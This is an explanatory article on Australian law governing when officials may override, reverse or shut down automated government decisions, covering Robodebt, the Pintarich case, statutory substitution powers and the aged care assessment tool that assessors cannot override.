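# Human override and shutdown rights for automated decision systems

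## What override, reversal and shutdown mean in law

Human override and shutdown rights are legal rules that let a person set aside a computer's decision, undo its effects, or stop the system that made it. They matter for automated decisions, in which a public agency or company lets software settle a question about someone's money, status or access, with no human or only a nominal one deciding the case. The operator is the agency or company that runs the system and answers for it, and the affected person is the one whose position changes. The law on when a human may step in has mostly developed statute by statute, and people tend to notice its gaps only after something has gone wrong on a large scale.

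### Robodebt

In Australia that happened with Robodebt, the popular name for an automated debt-collection system that the federal government (the Commonwealth) used between July 2015 and November 2019. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system took a benefit recipient's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period under review, a method known as income averaging. It then compared this notional fortnightly income with what the person had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, and the Commonwealth treated any apparent overpayment as a debt.

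Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns the worker A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 with no earnings, so it can produce a debt for benefits the worker was fully entitled to.

The Commonwealth asserted at least A$1.763 billion in such debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. During the class action, it admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging.

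The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a formal public inquiry that reported in July 2023, made two recommendations directly about automation. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the Commonwealth to consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the Commonwealth to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making, covering technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability. Neither recommendation includes a power to replace an individual decision or switch a system off, so on this wording the body could inspect and report on another scheme like Robodebt but could not stop it.

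Both recommendations were still unimplemented in September 2026. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) committed the government only to considering them, and public consultation closed in January 2025. Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a private member's bill introduced on 7 September 2026, would create a mandatory framework if passed. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a news article on Chaney's website, describes the government as unlikely to support the bill while it develops its own safeguards.

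### Four acts that look alike

People use "override" to mean several things that differ in law. Suppose a program cancels a woman's benefit because a data match wrongly shows that she has started full-time work.

An official can override a system's output before it takes effect. Suppose a program marks a benefit on Monday for cancellation on Friday. On Wednesday an official sees that the employment record belongs to someone else with the same name and removes the mark, so the payment arrives as usual. This is legally the easiest intervention because there is no decision yet to undo. But it requires time between the output and its effect, and there is none if the program cancels the benefit and sends the notice in the same second.

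After Friday, removing the mark has no effect. Someone has to make a new decision that the woman is still entitled, and that decision must legally replace the computer's. This is called substitution, and the officer needs legal authority to do it.

Reversal goes beyond substitution by paying her for the missed fortnights, restoring a concession card that lapsed with the benefit, and withdrawing any debt notice. A new decision that takes effect only from the day the officer makes it still leaves her short for the weeks in between. Australia's benefits statute covers resuming payment and the date of effect in separate sections. In the April 2015 text of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (1999), section 85 deals with resuming payment after a cancellation, and section 109 deals with the date from which a favourable decision on review takes effect.

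Robodebt shows how long reversal can take. The Commonwealth had already refunded A$707.9 million when the parties first settled the class action in 2020. The court's declarations of June 2021 gave legal effect to the Commonwealth's promises to withdraw the debts and refund the money. Compensation for the harm was separate, and a first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set the terms of a second settlement, which excludes the debts and interest on them from "financial loss" because earlier steps had dealt with those. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026, adding A$475 million in compensation, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the system stopped.

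The remaining act is to stop the system, either by suspending all or part of it for a time or by shutting it down. Both protect the next person whose record the program would have mismatched, but they do not restore the benefit already cancelled. A shutdown could also delay the repair if the same software processes reinstatements. But an officer who fixes the woman's case leaves the faulty data match running against everyone else.

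### Power, duty and right

A rule about any of these acts can take three forms. The difference between them becomes clear when nothing happens, for example, if the woman writes to the agency and nobody answers.

If the statute says that an official *may* restore the benefit, it creates a power. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for federal agencies, lists "may" among the words that signal discretion. The official can lawfully restore the benefit, but under a bare power the woman has little to enforce if the official never opens the file. If the statute says that an official *must consider* restoring it, it creates a duty, which the official breaches by doing nothing. She can then seek an order that somebody consider her case, though the official may still say no. If the statute says that she is *entitled* to have a human reconsider the cancellation,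 she has a right and can insist on that step herself, but the right usually does not extend to the money.

The social security statute contains all three forms. One section is headed "Obligation of Secretary to determine claim" and another "Right to withdraw". Under section 145, as listed in a 2022 version on the Federal Register of Legislation, the Secretary "may continue payment" while a review is pending. Continued payment would matter a great deal to someone with no other income, but the Secretary has only a power to provide it, not a duty.

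Powers often come with grounds, which are conditions that must hold before the official can act. The Australian tax commissioner may cancel interest on a late tax payment only if satisfied that a ground applies, such as that the taxpayer did not cause the delay and took reasonable steps to limit its effects, or that special circumstances make cancellation fair. A drafter who wants officials to correct computer errors has to choose whether to give them a power or a duty, and on what grounds. A narrow duty can protect people more than a wide power that nobody has to consider using.

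### Deeming clauses and finality

Unlike an official's decision, a program's output has no author whom the law can identify unless a statute supplies one, usually through a deeming clause. In the April 2015 text, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which dates from 2001, lets the Secretary, the head of the department, arrange for computer programs under the Secretary's control to be used for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. A decision made by such a program is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". The Act is in force, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists a compilation of 19 September 2026 as the latest, so anyone drafting from section 6A will need the wording from that version.

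Clauses like this are now common. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of federal legislation authorising automated decisions, some with safeguards and others without. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australian federal legislation, now tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The United Kingdom achieves a similar result without the legal fiction in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, under which a benefit decision may be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".

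A deeming clause establishes whose decision an automated output is, but it doesn't make that decision correct or lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman distinguishes the authority to make a decision from the authority to automate it, and a system needs both. Section 6A was law throughout Robodebt, but it did not validate debts that had no legal basis.

Section 6A also has no provision for taking a decision back. This matters because of a general principle that administrative lawyers call *functus officio*, under which an official who has finally exercised a power has used it up. The standard Australian statement comes from a refugee case, Semunigus. A tribunal member signed a decision and handed it to the registry, and the applicant's adviser sent in further submissions later that day. Justice Finn held that the submissions came too late. On this account, a decision is a conclusion reached by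 a mental process, followed by an overt act that makes it final, after which the decision-maker can't revisit it at will. The principle protects people as well as agencies, because someone who has been granted a benefit needs to know that the next officer to read the file can't simply change the result.

When the computer cancels a benefit, the deeming clause treats the cancellation as the Secretary's own decision. Under the principle of finality, the Secretary generally cannot decide again without some authority to do so. An officer who can see that the data match was wrong may therefore have no power to reverse the cancellation.

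The High Court held in Bhardwaj (2002) that a decision-maker can sometimes treat an earlier decision as no decision at all, and make it again, if it involved jurisdictional error, meaning a mistake that took it outside the legal power. An agency would be unwise to rely on this for routine corrections, because officials would have to judge for themselves whether each error was jurisdictional, and a court might later disagree. The exception also doesn't cover decisions that are lawful but bad, such as those that are harsh or based on out-of-date data.

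Most statutes therefore provide some way to change a decision after it is made, commonly merits review, in which a reviewer decides the case afresh instead of only checking that the first decision was lawful. But the affected person usually has to apply for merits review, and many people who receive a computer-generated letter assume that it is right. Officials can correct automated decisions on their own initiative only if the statute gives them that power, and it should specify who may use the power and on what grounds. Some newer Australian Acts give officials this kind of power to substitute a new decision for an automated one.

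### Whether there is a decision to override

All of this assumes that the computer produced a decision. Much of what software does inside an agency doesn't qualify. For example, a program that gathers income records for an officer to read doesn't produce a decision, because its output doesn't determine the outcome. A harder case is a document that looks exactly like a decision but that nobody meant to make.

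*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in the Federal Court of Australia, concerned a computer-generated letter about a tax debt. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked for all the interest to be waived. A tax officer discussed payment with both men, then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The officer did not read the letter that the system generated and sent. It said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included interest. The figure was only slightly more than the tax itself. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it formally decided to waive only part of the interest.

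Pintarich argued that the letter was a decision to waive the interest, so the power could not be used again and the 2016 decision was invalid. Both sides accepted that this followed if the letter was a decision, but they disputed whether it was one.

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. They still ruled against him because no decision to waive the interest had been made. Adopting Justice Finn's description, they held that such a decision needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, and had wrongly believed that an officer of that rank could not waive so much. The majority conceded that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often". They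 added that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

Justice Kerr dissented, and expected this kind of mismatch to become more common as agencies automated. Kerr wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers already make decisions in bulk without any human mental process. Kerr would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but a letter about a tax debt, sent in the Deputy Commissioner's name by an officer with authority over the matter, would pass. Kerr saw no difference between this case and one in which an official dictates a letter, gets back a garbled version and signs it unread.

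The majority's view stands because the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Huggins, 2018). In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins criticises the result for letting officials retract statements their computers have sent to people.

Kerr seems to have the better argument about automation, though the majority's rule is narrower than it looks. The majority accepted that their description of a decision may not fit every legal issue, and the case concerned a human who used a template, not a program built to decide. If the rule were applied to full automation, the claim that anyone had decided a case would, oddly, be weaker the less any official thought about it. A deeming clause removes most of that difficulty. It might not have helped Pintarich, because section 6A's wording covers decisions that a program makes, and a letter template that prints the wrong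 sentence arguably hasn't made one.

The tax office was able to withdraw from a computer-generated promise without using an override power or having to satisfy any ground for one, which is troubling for override rights. The same reasoning could hurt a person who wants to challenge an adverse letter, if the agency replies that there is no decision to review. Drafters can deal with both problems by stating which outputs count as decisions, and from what moment.

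### The four bodies of law

Most of the rules so far come from administrative statutes, which bind public agencies and contain little about private companies. These statutes determine who may make a decision, whether it can be reopened, and the date from which a correction takes effect.

Data protection law applies to both companies and agencies because it governs the use of personal data. Its main contribution is the affected person's right to human intervention, which means that someone with authority reconsiders the decision on request. The best-known source of this right is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). AI-specific law focuses on the system rather than the individual case. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for instance, concerns the design of high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them. A system can meet such a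 design rule even if a particular claimant has no way to get a new decision.

Payment and contract law determines whether a transfer of money can be undone and whether an agreement is binding, which matters more as software begins to buy things and move funds. Contract law might also have helped Pintarich. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the tax office was estopped (legally barred) from going back on it after he had paid. He did, but he had not argued either point at trial, and all three judges refused to let him raise them on appeal, although Kerr thought the new grounds "not without potential merit".

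## Choosing when an official may replace an automated decision

A statute that lets officials replace automated decisions must also state the grounds for doing so. An official may be unable to change a decision they can see is wrong if the grounds are too narrow, but people can't rely on the automated decisions they receive if the grounds are too wide. Australian federal Acts contain several different grounds, which Parliament wrote at different times for visas, medicines and ships. An official could correct some errors under one Act but not under another.

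### Automation with no substitution power

Some provisions, such as section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, authorise automated decisions without giving officials a power to replace them. An officer who notices an error then has to look for that power elsewhere, such as in the Act's general review provisions.

*Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to a Senate committee from researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, criticises the ad hoc way the federal provisions on computer decisions came about. It calls on the government to audit all these provisions against the Ombudsman's guide.

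An Act may not need a specific power to replace automated decisions if its other provisions already let officials reopen a case without waiting for an application. The drafter has to check that this general power exists and that it covers decisions a program made.

### A certified fault and a better result

The narrowest of these powers is in the Migration Act 1958. In the compilation of 4 June 2026 on the Federal Register of Legislation, section 495A lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under specified parts of migration law, and treats the Minister as having made them. Section 495B then lets the Minister substitute a new decision if all of these conditions hold:

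- An officer has signed a certificate that relates to the program and to the decision in question.
- The certificate states that the program "was not functioning correctly".
- The Minister could have made the new decision under the same provision as the old one.
- The new decision is "more favourable to the applicant".

Even then, the Minister "does not have a duty to consider whether to exercise the power", whether or not the applicant asks. The Biosecurity Act and National Health Act powers discussed below also use the word "may", but neither expressly excludes a duty to consider using it. Under section 496, the Minister can delegate the power to officials, who can then use it without waiting for the Minister.

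Section 495B(3) is worth copying whatever ground a drafter chooses. Under it, the power applies despite any contrary Commonwealth law or common law rule. This removes the argument that the first decision used up the Minister's authority, which could otherwise be raised against every correction.

### An incorrect decision

Under section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, which applies to the part of the Act on subsidised medicines, a "responsible person" may substitute a decision for a computer program's if satisfied that "the decision made by the operation of the computer program is incorrect" (subsection (5), AustLII text of April 2024). The responsible person is the Minister, the departmental Secretary or the Chief Executive Medicare, depending on who arranged for the program's use. The Act requires neither a certificate nor a better result for the person affected.

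The Chief Executive Medicare can replace a wrong decision whatever caused the error, including bad code or an out-of-date record. The official could use the power to withdraw an approval as well as to grant one. A note to the subsection refers to Part VIIA of the Act for review of the substituted decision, which matters most to someone left worse off by the correction.

The word "incorrect" in section 101B(5) may not cover a lawful decision that doesn't suit the case. Australian tribunals that conduct merits review look for the "correct or preferable" decision, because some questions have one right answer and others leave the decision-maker a choice among several lawful answers. Section 101B(5) mentions only correctness. Suppose an Act lets an official approve a treatment for up to six months, and the program always approves three. Three months may not suit a patient who needs six, but the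 decision is lawful and hard to call incorrect.

The section also doesn't specify whether the official should judge correctness by the information the program had or by the information available now. The more natural reading is that a wrong result counts as incorrect even if the program processed its data perfectly. A drafter could remove the doubt by writing, for example, "incorrect on the information now available".

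### A more appropriate decision

Under section 541A(7) of the Biosecurity Act 2015, a biosecurity officer may replace an electronic decision if satisfied that it "is not consistent with the objects of this Act" or that "another decision is more appropriate in the circumstances", so the officer doesn't have to find an error. The Parliament of Australia's *Agriculture Legislation Amendment (Streamlining Administration) Act 2021* inserted this section with effect from 2 March 2021, and put almost identical grounds into section 20A of the Imported Food Control Act 1992. The first ground probably adds little, since a decision that works against the Act's objects will nearly always be less appropriate than one that serves them.

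Two other features make this power easier to use than the Migration Act's. Ordinary biosecurity officers hold it without needing a delegation from a minister or agency head. Under subsection (8), an electronic decision has no effect to the extent that it conflicts with an earlier human decision about the same thing. Without such a rule, the program could process a case again after an officer had corrected it and restore the error. Neither section 495B nor section 101B contains a rule like this.

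The Director of Biosecurity's *Replacement Explanatory Statement, Biosecurity (Electronic Decisions) Determination 2023* (2024) gives an example of when an officer may replace a computer program's decision. Operators of commercial ships use the program to send health information to the Agriculture Department before they reach port. If someone on board falls ill, the operator must submit an update, and the program then decides whether to require a health questionnaire and documents such as the medical log. If a telecommunications outage stopped the update from arriving in time, the program would require nothing. An officer can replace that decision and ask for the information.

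The statement also lists factors an officer might weigh before replacing a decision, including how accurate the available information is, how quickly someone has to decide, and whether the documents exist. These factors are explanatory and do not appear in section 541A. The department keeps a record of each substitution. If an audit finds that the program got a decision wrong, the Director or a delegate can also change the program's rules.

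Such a broad ground may be easier to accept here because the decisions are minor. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Biosecurity (Electronic Decisions) Determination 2023* (2023), which was in force in August 2026, authorises the program to make decisions under only four subsections. All four are about requiring answers or documents, which the Director regards as preliminary steps that don't need merits review. Even so, a ship's master who ignores such a demand can face a civil penalty and, in some cases, prosecution.

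For a pension or a visa, a "more appropriate" standard would give officials much more power. An official could withdraw a lawful approval simply because they took a different view of the case. The standard could also reduce the consistency that automation is supposed to bring, because two people with identical facts might get different results if only one of them knew which official to contact.

### Four errors under each ground

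A hypothetical carers' allowance illustrates the practical differences. It goes to carers who earn less than A$1,000 a fortnight, and a program decides every claim.

Ana earns A$600 a fortnight. Because of a coding error, the program compares her monthly income of A$1,300 with the fortnightly limit and refuses her claim. Ben earns A$3,000 a fortnight, but a software update has accidentally removed the income test, so the program grants his claim.

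Chris lost his job last month and now earns nothing. Under the statute, officials choose a suitable period for measuring income, and the agency's policy is to average the past year. The program applies that policy as designed and refuses him. Dana earns A$600 a fortnight, but the program refuses her because her file contains the pay record of a better-paid person with the same name.

| Error | No substitution power | Certified fault and more favourable result (section 495B) | "Incorrect" (section 101B(5)) | "More appropriate" (section 541A(7)) |
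|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A fault wrongly refuses Ana | No | Yes, if an officer certifies the fault | Yes | Yes |
| (b) A fault wrongly grants Ben's claim | No | No, because a refusal is less favourable | Yes | Yes |
| (c) The program works as designed, but the rule misfits Chris | No | Probably not, because the result is lawful | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes, if the Act leaves room for a different result |
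| (d) The input data about Dana were wrong | No | Doubtful, because a decision based on a mistaken fact can be valid | Yes, if "incorrect" describes the result | Yes |

The table shows only whether an official can replace the decision under the ground in question. Ana, Chris and Dana might still be able to apply for merits review. The table also takes each ground out of the context of its Act, whereas a court would read the words in that context.

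If the twelve-month average were in the statute instead of the agency's policy, even the "more appropriate" ground would not help Chris, because the officer making the new decision would still have to follow the Act. Section 495B makes this limit explicit by requiring that the new decision be available under the same provision.

Helping Chris would then require a power to depart from the ordinary rules. The Migration Act includes such a power, but it applies to tribunal decisions, not computer decisions. Section 351, as published on AustLII, lets the Minister replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the Minister thinks this is in the public interest. The Minister is not bound by the regulations and can make a decision that the tribunal could not have made. The Minister must act personally and put a statement about the decision before each House of Parliament.

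These conditions make sense for a power to set rules aside, but they wouldn't work for thousands of automated refusals. If a statutory rule regularly produces bad results, Parliament needs to amend it or give ordinary officials discretion in cases of hardship.

### Who certifies a fault, and whether a bad rule is one

Under section 271(1)(l) of the Migration Act, a fault certificate needs only the signature of "an officer". The officer doesn't need technical knowledge or independence from the team that runs the program, and the provision doesn't oblige anyone to issue a certificate when an applicant asks. An applicant who can demonstrate the fault still needs an officer to agree to certify it and then the Minister, or a delegate, to agree to consider the case.

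The Act also defines a working program in legal terms. Under section 271(5), a program is functioning correctly if its outcomes comply with the Act and regulations, and if they "would be valid" had the Minister reached them without the program. A program with a serious bug is therefore functioning correctly for any applicant whose result happens to be lawful, while a program that does exactly what its designers wanted can be faulty because they misread the Act.

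Under this definition, a bad rule is a fault if it is unlawful, but not if it is merely harsh. That is better than leaving "fault" undefined. Brennan and colleagues cite the Targeted Compliance Framework, an automated system for suspending and cancelling jobseekers' payments. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the employment department's cancellations under it were unlawful, in a report subtitled *when the law is changed but the system isn't*. If "fault" meant only a technical breakdown, an agency could argue that such a program never had one because it kept following its original rules. Section 271(5) would rule out that argument.

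An official who has a discretion can't lawfully apply a policy so rigidly that nobody considers the individual case. Someone could therefore argue that the program's decision to refuse Chris would have been invalid if an official had made it in the same mechanical way. That argument would probably fail, though it isn't hopeless, because section 271(5) depends on outcomes, and an official who considered Chris's circumstances might lawfully have refused him too.

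Section 495B may not help people who were refused because of wrong data. Visa decisions often depend on whether the Minister is satisfied that an applicant meets the criteria, and a decision based on a mistaken record may still be valid. If so, a program that refused someone because of another person's record was "functioning correctly", and the section offers no remedy. The answer would change if validity depended on the fact itself rather than on the Minister's satisfaction. People in Dana's position have about the strongest claim to a correction, so a drafter who wants to keep a fault requirement should list wrong input data as a separate ground.

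This definition also limits the certificate's usefulness. An officer can certify a fault only after concluding that the decision was unlawful, and the agency could often have treated such a decision as void already under Bhardwaj. Section 495B is still valuable because it removes the uncertainty, but it helps least with decisions that are lawful and wrong.

Officials may be reluctant to sign a certificate because it also serves as prima facie evidence in migration proceedings, meaning a court or tribunal can accept it as proof unless someone shows otherwise. If an officer certifies that a program malfunctioned throughout March, everyone refused in March can cite the certificate. The officer could avoid this by limiting the certificate to a single outcome. The same provision lets an officer certify that the program was working, which puts the applicant at a disadvantage from the start.

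One clear use of a finding of fault is to identify other people with the same problem. Drafters could keep the certificate but stop making it a condition for helping one person. It could instead create a duty to find every decision the fault affected and consider correcting each one.

### Corrections only in the person's favour

The requirement that the new decision be more favourable protects people who have relied on an automated one. Someone who receives a visa may resign from a job and move to Australia. Under section 495B, an official can't take the visa back by saying that the computer made a mistake. The department would have to use one of the Act's separate powers to cancel visas, subject to any conditions and rights of review that apply.

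The drawback is that mistakes like Ben's remain unless another power covers them, and these can be the larger share. According to an audit that Brennan and colleagues cite, the Services Australia system that calculates fortnightly pension rates underpaid people by an estimated A$1.33 billion between July 2021 and June 2024, and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion. Those totals may include errors that didn't come from the software. But if officials could only raise pension rates, they could correct errors worth roughly a quarter of the combined total.

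A drafter also has to consider which decisions the program can make. In The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*, the Department of Home Affairs explained that its long-standing computer processing includes decisions to grant visas, including student visas. Brennan and colleagues would generally prohibit automating discretionary decisions, except where the discretion clearly benefits the affected person. If a program can only approve claims, nearly all its wrong decisions will be wrong approvals, so an official who may only make decisions more favourable will have almost nothing to correct. That condition is much more useful for programs that refuse, cancel or reduce.

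A rule that lets officials replace an automated decision only with one more favourable to the person subject to it is unsuitable where the statute protects other people. In the biosecurity example, the officer corrects the program by placing an extra burden on the ship's operator. Under such a rule, the officer could not impose that burden and would be left without information about a possible disease on board.

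Section 495B specifies that "favourable" means favourable to the applicant, but it gives no way of measuring the applicant's interests. One visa might allow a longer stay than another but lack the other's right to work. A higher fortnightly payment might push someone over the income limit for a rent subsidy. In child support, a better result for one parent is usually worse for the other.

The statute could treat a new decision as more favourable if the affected person agrees to it after an official has explained the consequences. This would resolve many disputes over whether a decision is more favourable, but it doesn't work where two people have opposing interests, because both need a chance to be heard.

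For payments and legal status, officials should probably have broader grounds for improving a person's position than for worsening it. They could improve it whenever another decision is more appropriate, but worsen it only if the automated decision was incorrect, and only after giving the person notice and time to respond. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes a similar procedure for debts in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The agency would have to notify a person that a debt exists and why, allow participants 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover the money. Although those rules cover debts rather than the replacement of decisions, the same steps would suit withdrawing an automated approval. In urgent cases, such as a risk of disease, officials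 would need to be able to act first and hear objections afterwards.

### The proposals of 2026

No current federal proposal in Australia settles which ground should be standard. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (last updated 5 March 2026), which is non-binding advice for departments preparing legislation, does not recommend one. It requires departments to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who takes ultimate responsibility for automated decisions. It also tells them to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating a decision that may involve discretion or judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence.

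The guidance on substitution mostly lists questions for the department to answer. One is whether a person can seek merits review of the substituted decision, which the National Health Act addresses in its note on Part VIIA. Another is what happens if the official who made the substitution must also review decisions under the Act. Section 541A(6) of the Biosecurity Act avoids a related problem by providing that the Director has not made an automated decision "personally" for the purposes of the review sections.

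The bill to amend the NDIS, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability, makes the choice of ground for replacing an automated decision more urgent. The government introduced it on 14 May 2026, according to the Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS ‘Future Generations’ Bill* (2026). The latest amendments reached the Senate on 18 August, and the department's summary of them lists no change to the automation provisions. The bill had not yet passed then, so anyone working with these provisions will need to check whether it has since passed and in what form.

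Proposed section 59B(4) would let the CEO of the NDIS agency arrange for programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind. Under proposed section 59C(2), the Minister could specify more provisions for automation by legislative instrument, without a new Act. Brennan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no Australian law has explicitly authorised the automation of discretionary decisions before, though section 541A(4) of the Biosecurity Act already allows an electronic decision "without any state of mind being formed", and the Director of Biosecurity describes the decisions automated under it as discretionary. Those decisions are requests for information from ships, based on objective criteria, which is different from deciding how much support a disabled person needs.

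Santow and Sacher (University of Technology Sydney website, 2026) explain that a more senior officer can currently review important NDIS decisions internally. A bill would remove this review for automated decisions and let the CEO intervene when the CEO sees fit. They note that an override replaces internal review in visa cases, and that officials use it only in highly exceptional circumstances.

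Their criticism is persuasive because, when a program makes evaluative decisions, many of its mistakes will be like Chris's, where the result is lawful but doesn't suit the person. Correcting these mistakes requires broad grounds for intervention and enough officials with authority to look at individual cases. A CEO's power to intervene could be broad enough but still reach too few cases, unless the CEO delegates it widely and staff have to consider requests. Brennan and colleagues would instead let officers substitute the "correct or preferable" decision, provided that it is at least as accurate as the original and consistent with human rights principles. They would also restore internal and external merits review.

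The government has separately promised general rules. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, as one of five AI safety priorities. The announced aim is fair, accurate and transparent decision-making, which does not specify when an official could replace a decision. In September, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to safeguards. Both accounts can be right if the government has committed to developing a framework but not to any specific contents.

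The Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, a private member's bill proposed by Kate Chaney MP, would require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions across the federal government, according to her summary. Chaney contrasts this with the government's fix for automated aged care assessments, which covers only cases that are "clearly incorrect".

*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), published in March, sets out the policy behind the bill. For high-risk uses, a human would be "required to check" an automated decision and "permitted to override and modify" it. The paper does not require a specific ground for the override, such as a fault or an incorrect result. High-risk uses could include decisions that significantly affect a person's rights, such as cancelling a benefit, as well as very complex decisions and those with little human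 oversight.

This approach requires an official to review decisions and allows them to change the result, so it avoids the main weakness of section 495B, under which nobody has to review decisions at all. It also moves some of the review earlier, so that an official can stop a mistake before it takes effect. But careful review takes a lot of staff time. If an agency makes hundreds of thousands of high-risk decisions a year, it will be tempted to spend a few seconds on each, and a check that brief would seldom find an error like Dana's.

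Chaney also wants external reviewers to be able to remake high-risk decisions manually. The paper describes an arrangement, already used in aged care and expected in the NDIS, that only lets a reviewer reassess the person and enter the new information into the same tool. This would be enough for Dana, because the tool would produce the right answer from the right data, but Ana and Chris would get the same refusal. The official therefore needs express authority to decide the case without the program, whatever ground a drafter chooses.

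## A case in full: the aged care algorithm that assessors could not override

Australia's aged care system shows what can happen when officials lack that authority. A computer program called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines how much government-funded help an older person gets at home and their priority in the queue for it. A trained assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, but since 1 November 2025 assessors have been unable to change the result, even if they think it is clinically wrong. During 2026 the Senate, the government and the Commonwealth Ombudsman each proposed a different ground for an override, but assessors still had no override power in early December.

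### From an interview to a funding level

The IAT assesses people for Support at Home, the federal program that pays for services such as nursing, physiotherapy and cleaning so that older people can stay in their own homes. When the program began in November 2025, its eight main funding levels ranged from about A$10,700 to about A$78,100 a year.

The assessor asks about things such as how well the person walks, remembers things and copes with daily tasks. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the IAT contains 11 assessment tools that researchers had already validated. Experts built the scoring by estimating how much support someone would need based on their answers. An algorithm now applies the scoring to each set of answers and produces a funding level. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains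 that a separate algorithm assigns the priority category. That category ranges from standard to urgent and affects how long the person waits for the money.

Either result can be wrong while the other is right. A man might get the right funding level but such a low priority that he waits for months. An override that covered only funding levels wouldn't help him.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing insists that the IAT is not artificial intelligence. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reports that the department describes it as a rule-based process outlined in the Aged Care Rules 2025. Fixed rules make a result easier to predict for someone who has the rules, but they may also make it harder to correct. If the Rules prescribe how answers lead to a funding level, an official who thinks the level is too low cannot lawfully choose another. An override for this system therefore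 has to let someone depart from the prescribed calculation.

### How assessors lost the power to adjust results

Assessors could once change the IAT's results. HelloCare describes a May 2025 guide for assessors that allowed them to accept or adjust the results and encouraged them to consider the older person's goals and add their own recommendations where needed. The software also had buttons for overriding a result.

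The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government had already decided to remove the power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024. The guide may have described arrangements that applied only until the new program started, but it meant assessors were learning to use a function a year after the government had decided to abolish it.

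The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a freedom of information release, includes an email between officials with the subject "Dot points on override", marked high importance and sent on 14 October 2025, shortly before the launch. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says other emails show that three days before the launch, the department alerted the Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, to the loss of the override.

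The change took effect on 1 November 2025, along with the new Aged Care Act. The government had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override, according to Aged Care Guide's report on a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question officials about spending and administration. HelloCare (2026) reports that the aged care consultant Lynda Henderson, a member of the IAT's design working group, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions. Independent senator David Pocock asked the department what the point of having assessors was if they could not override the tool and it did not take their qualitative input into account.

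Assessors still collect the information, and a skilled interviewer will get better answers than a form would. But a conscientious assessor who can't change the result can still change the answers, for example by recording that a woman "always" needs help to shower when she needs it most days. There is no published evidence of how often assessors do this, but they have a clear incentive to. Unlike an open override, which would leave a record with reasons, an altered answer is invisible and distorts the data that the department uses to adjust the algorithm.

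### What the complaints and reviews show

Many of the early complaints concerned motor neurone disease (MND), which progressively paralyses the body and can worsen much faster than people move through the aged care queue. In a *Senate Speech* on aged care, Senator Paul Scarr raised the case of a person with MND who had sought more support, and said he was increasingly concerned that assessors could not override the algorithms. MND Australia, a patient organisation, wanted assessors to be able to override decisions that were "clearly wrong". It also cited the view of the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine that the algorithm was not clinically robust.

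A special rule for MND can help people with that diagnosis, but not people with other unusual conditions. The petition's author describes a partner with a brain tumour who was on level 3 of four under the old program and was placed on level 3 of eight under the new one. The new level 3 brings far less support, and the couple expected to give up the physiotherapy that kept the partner walking.

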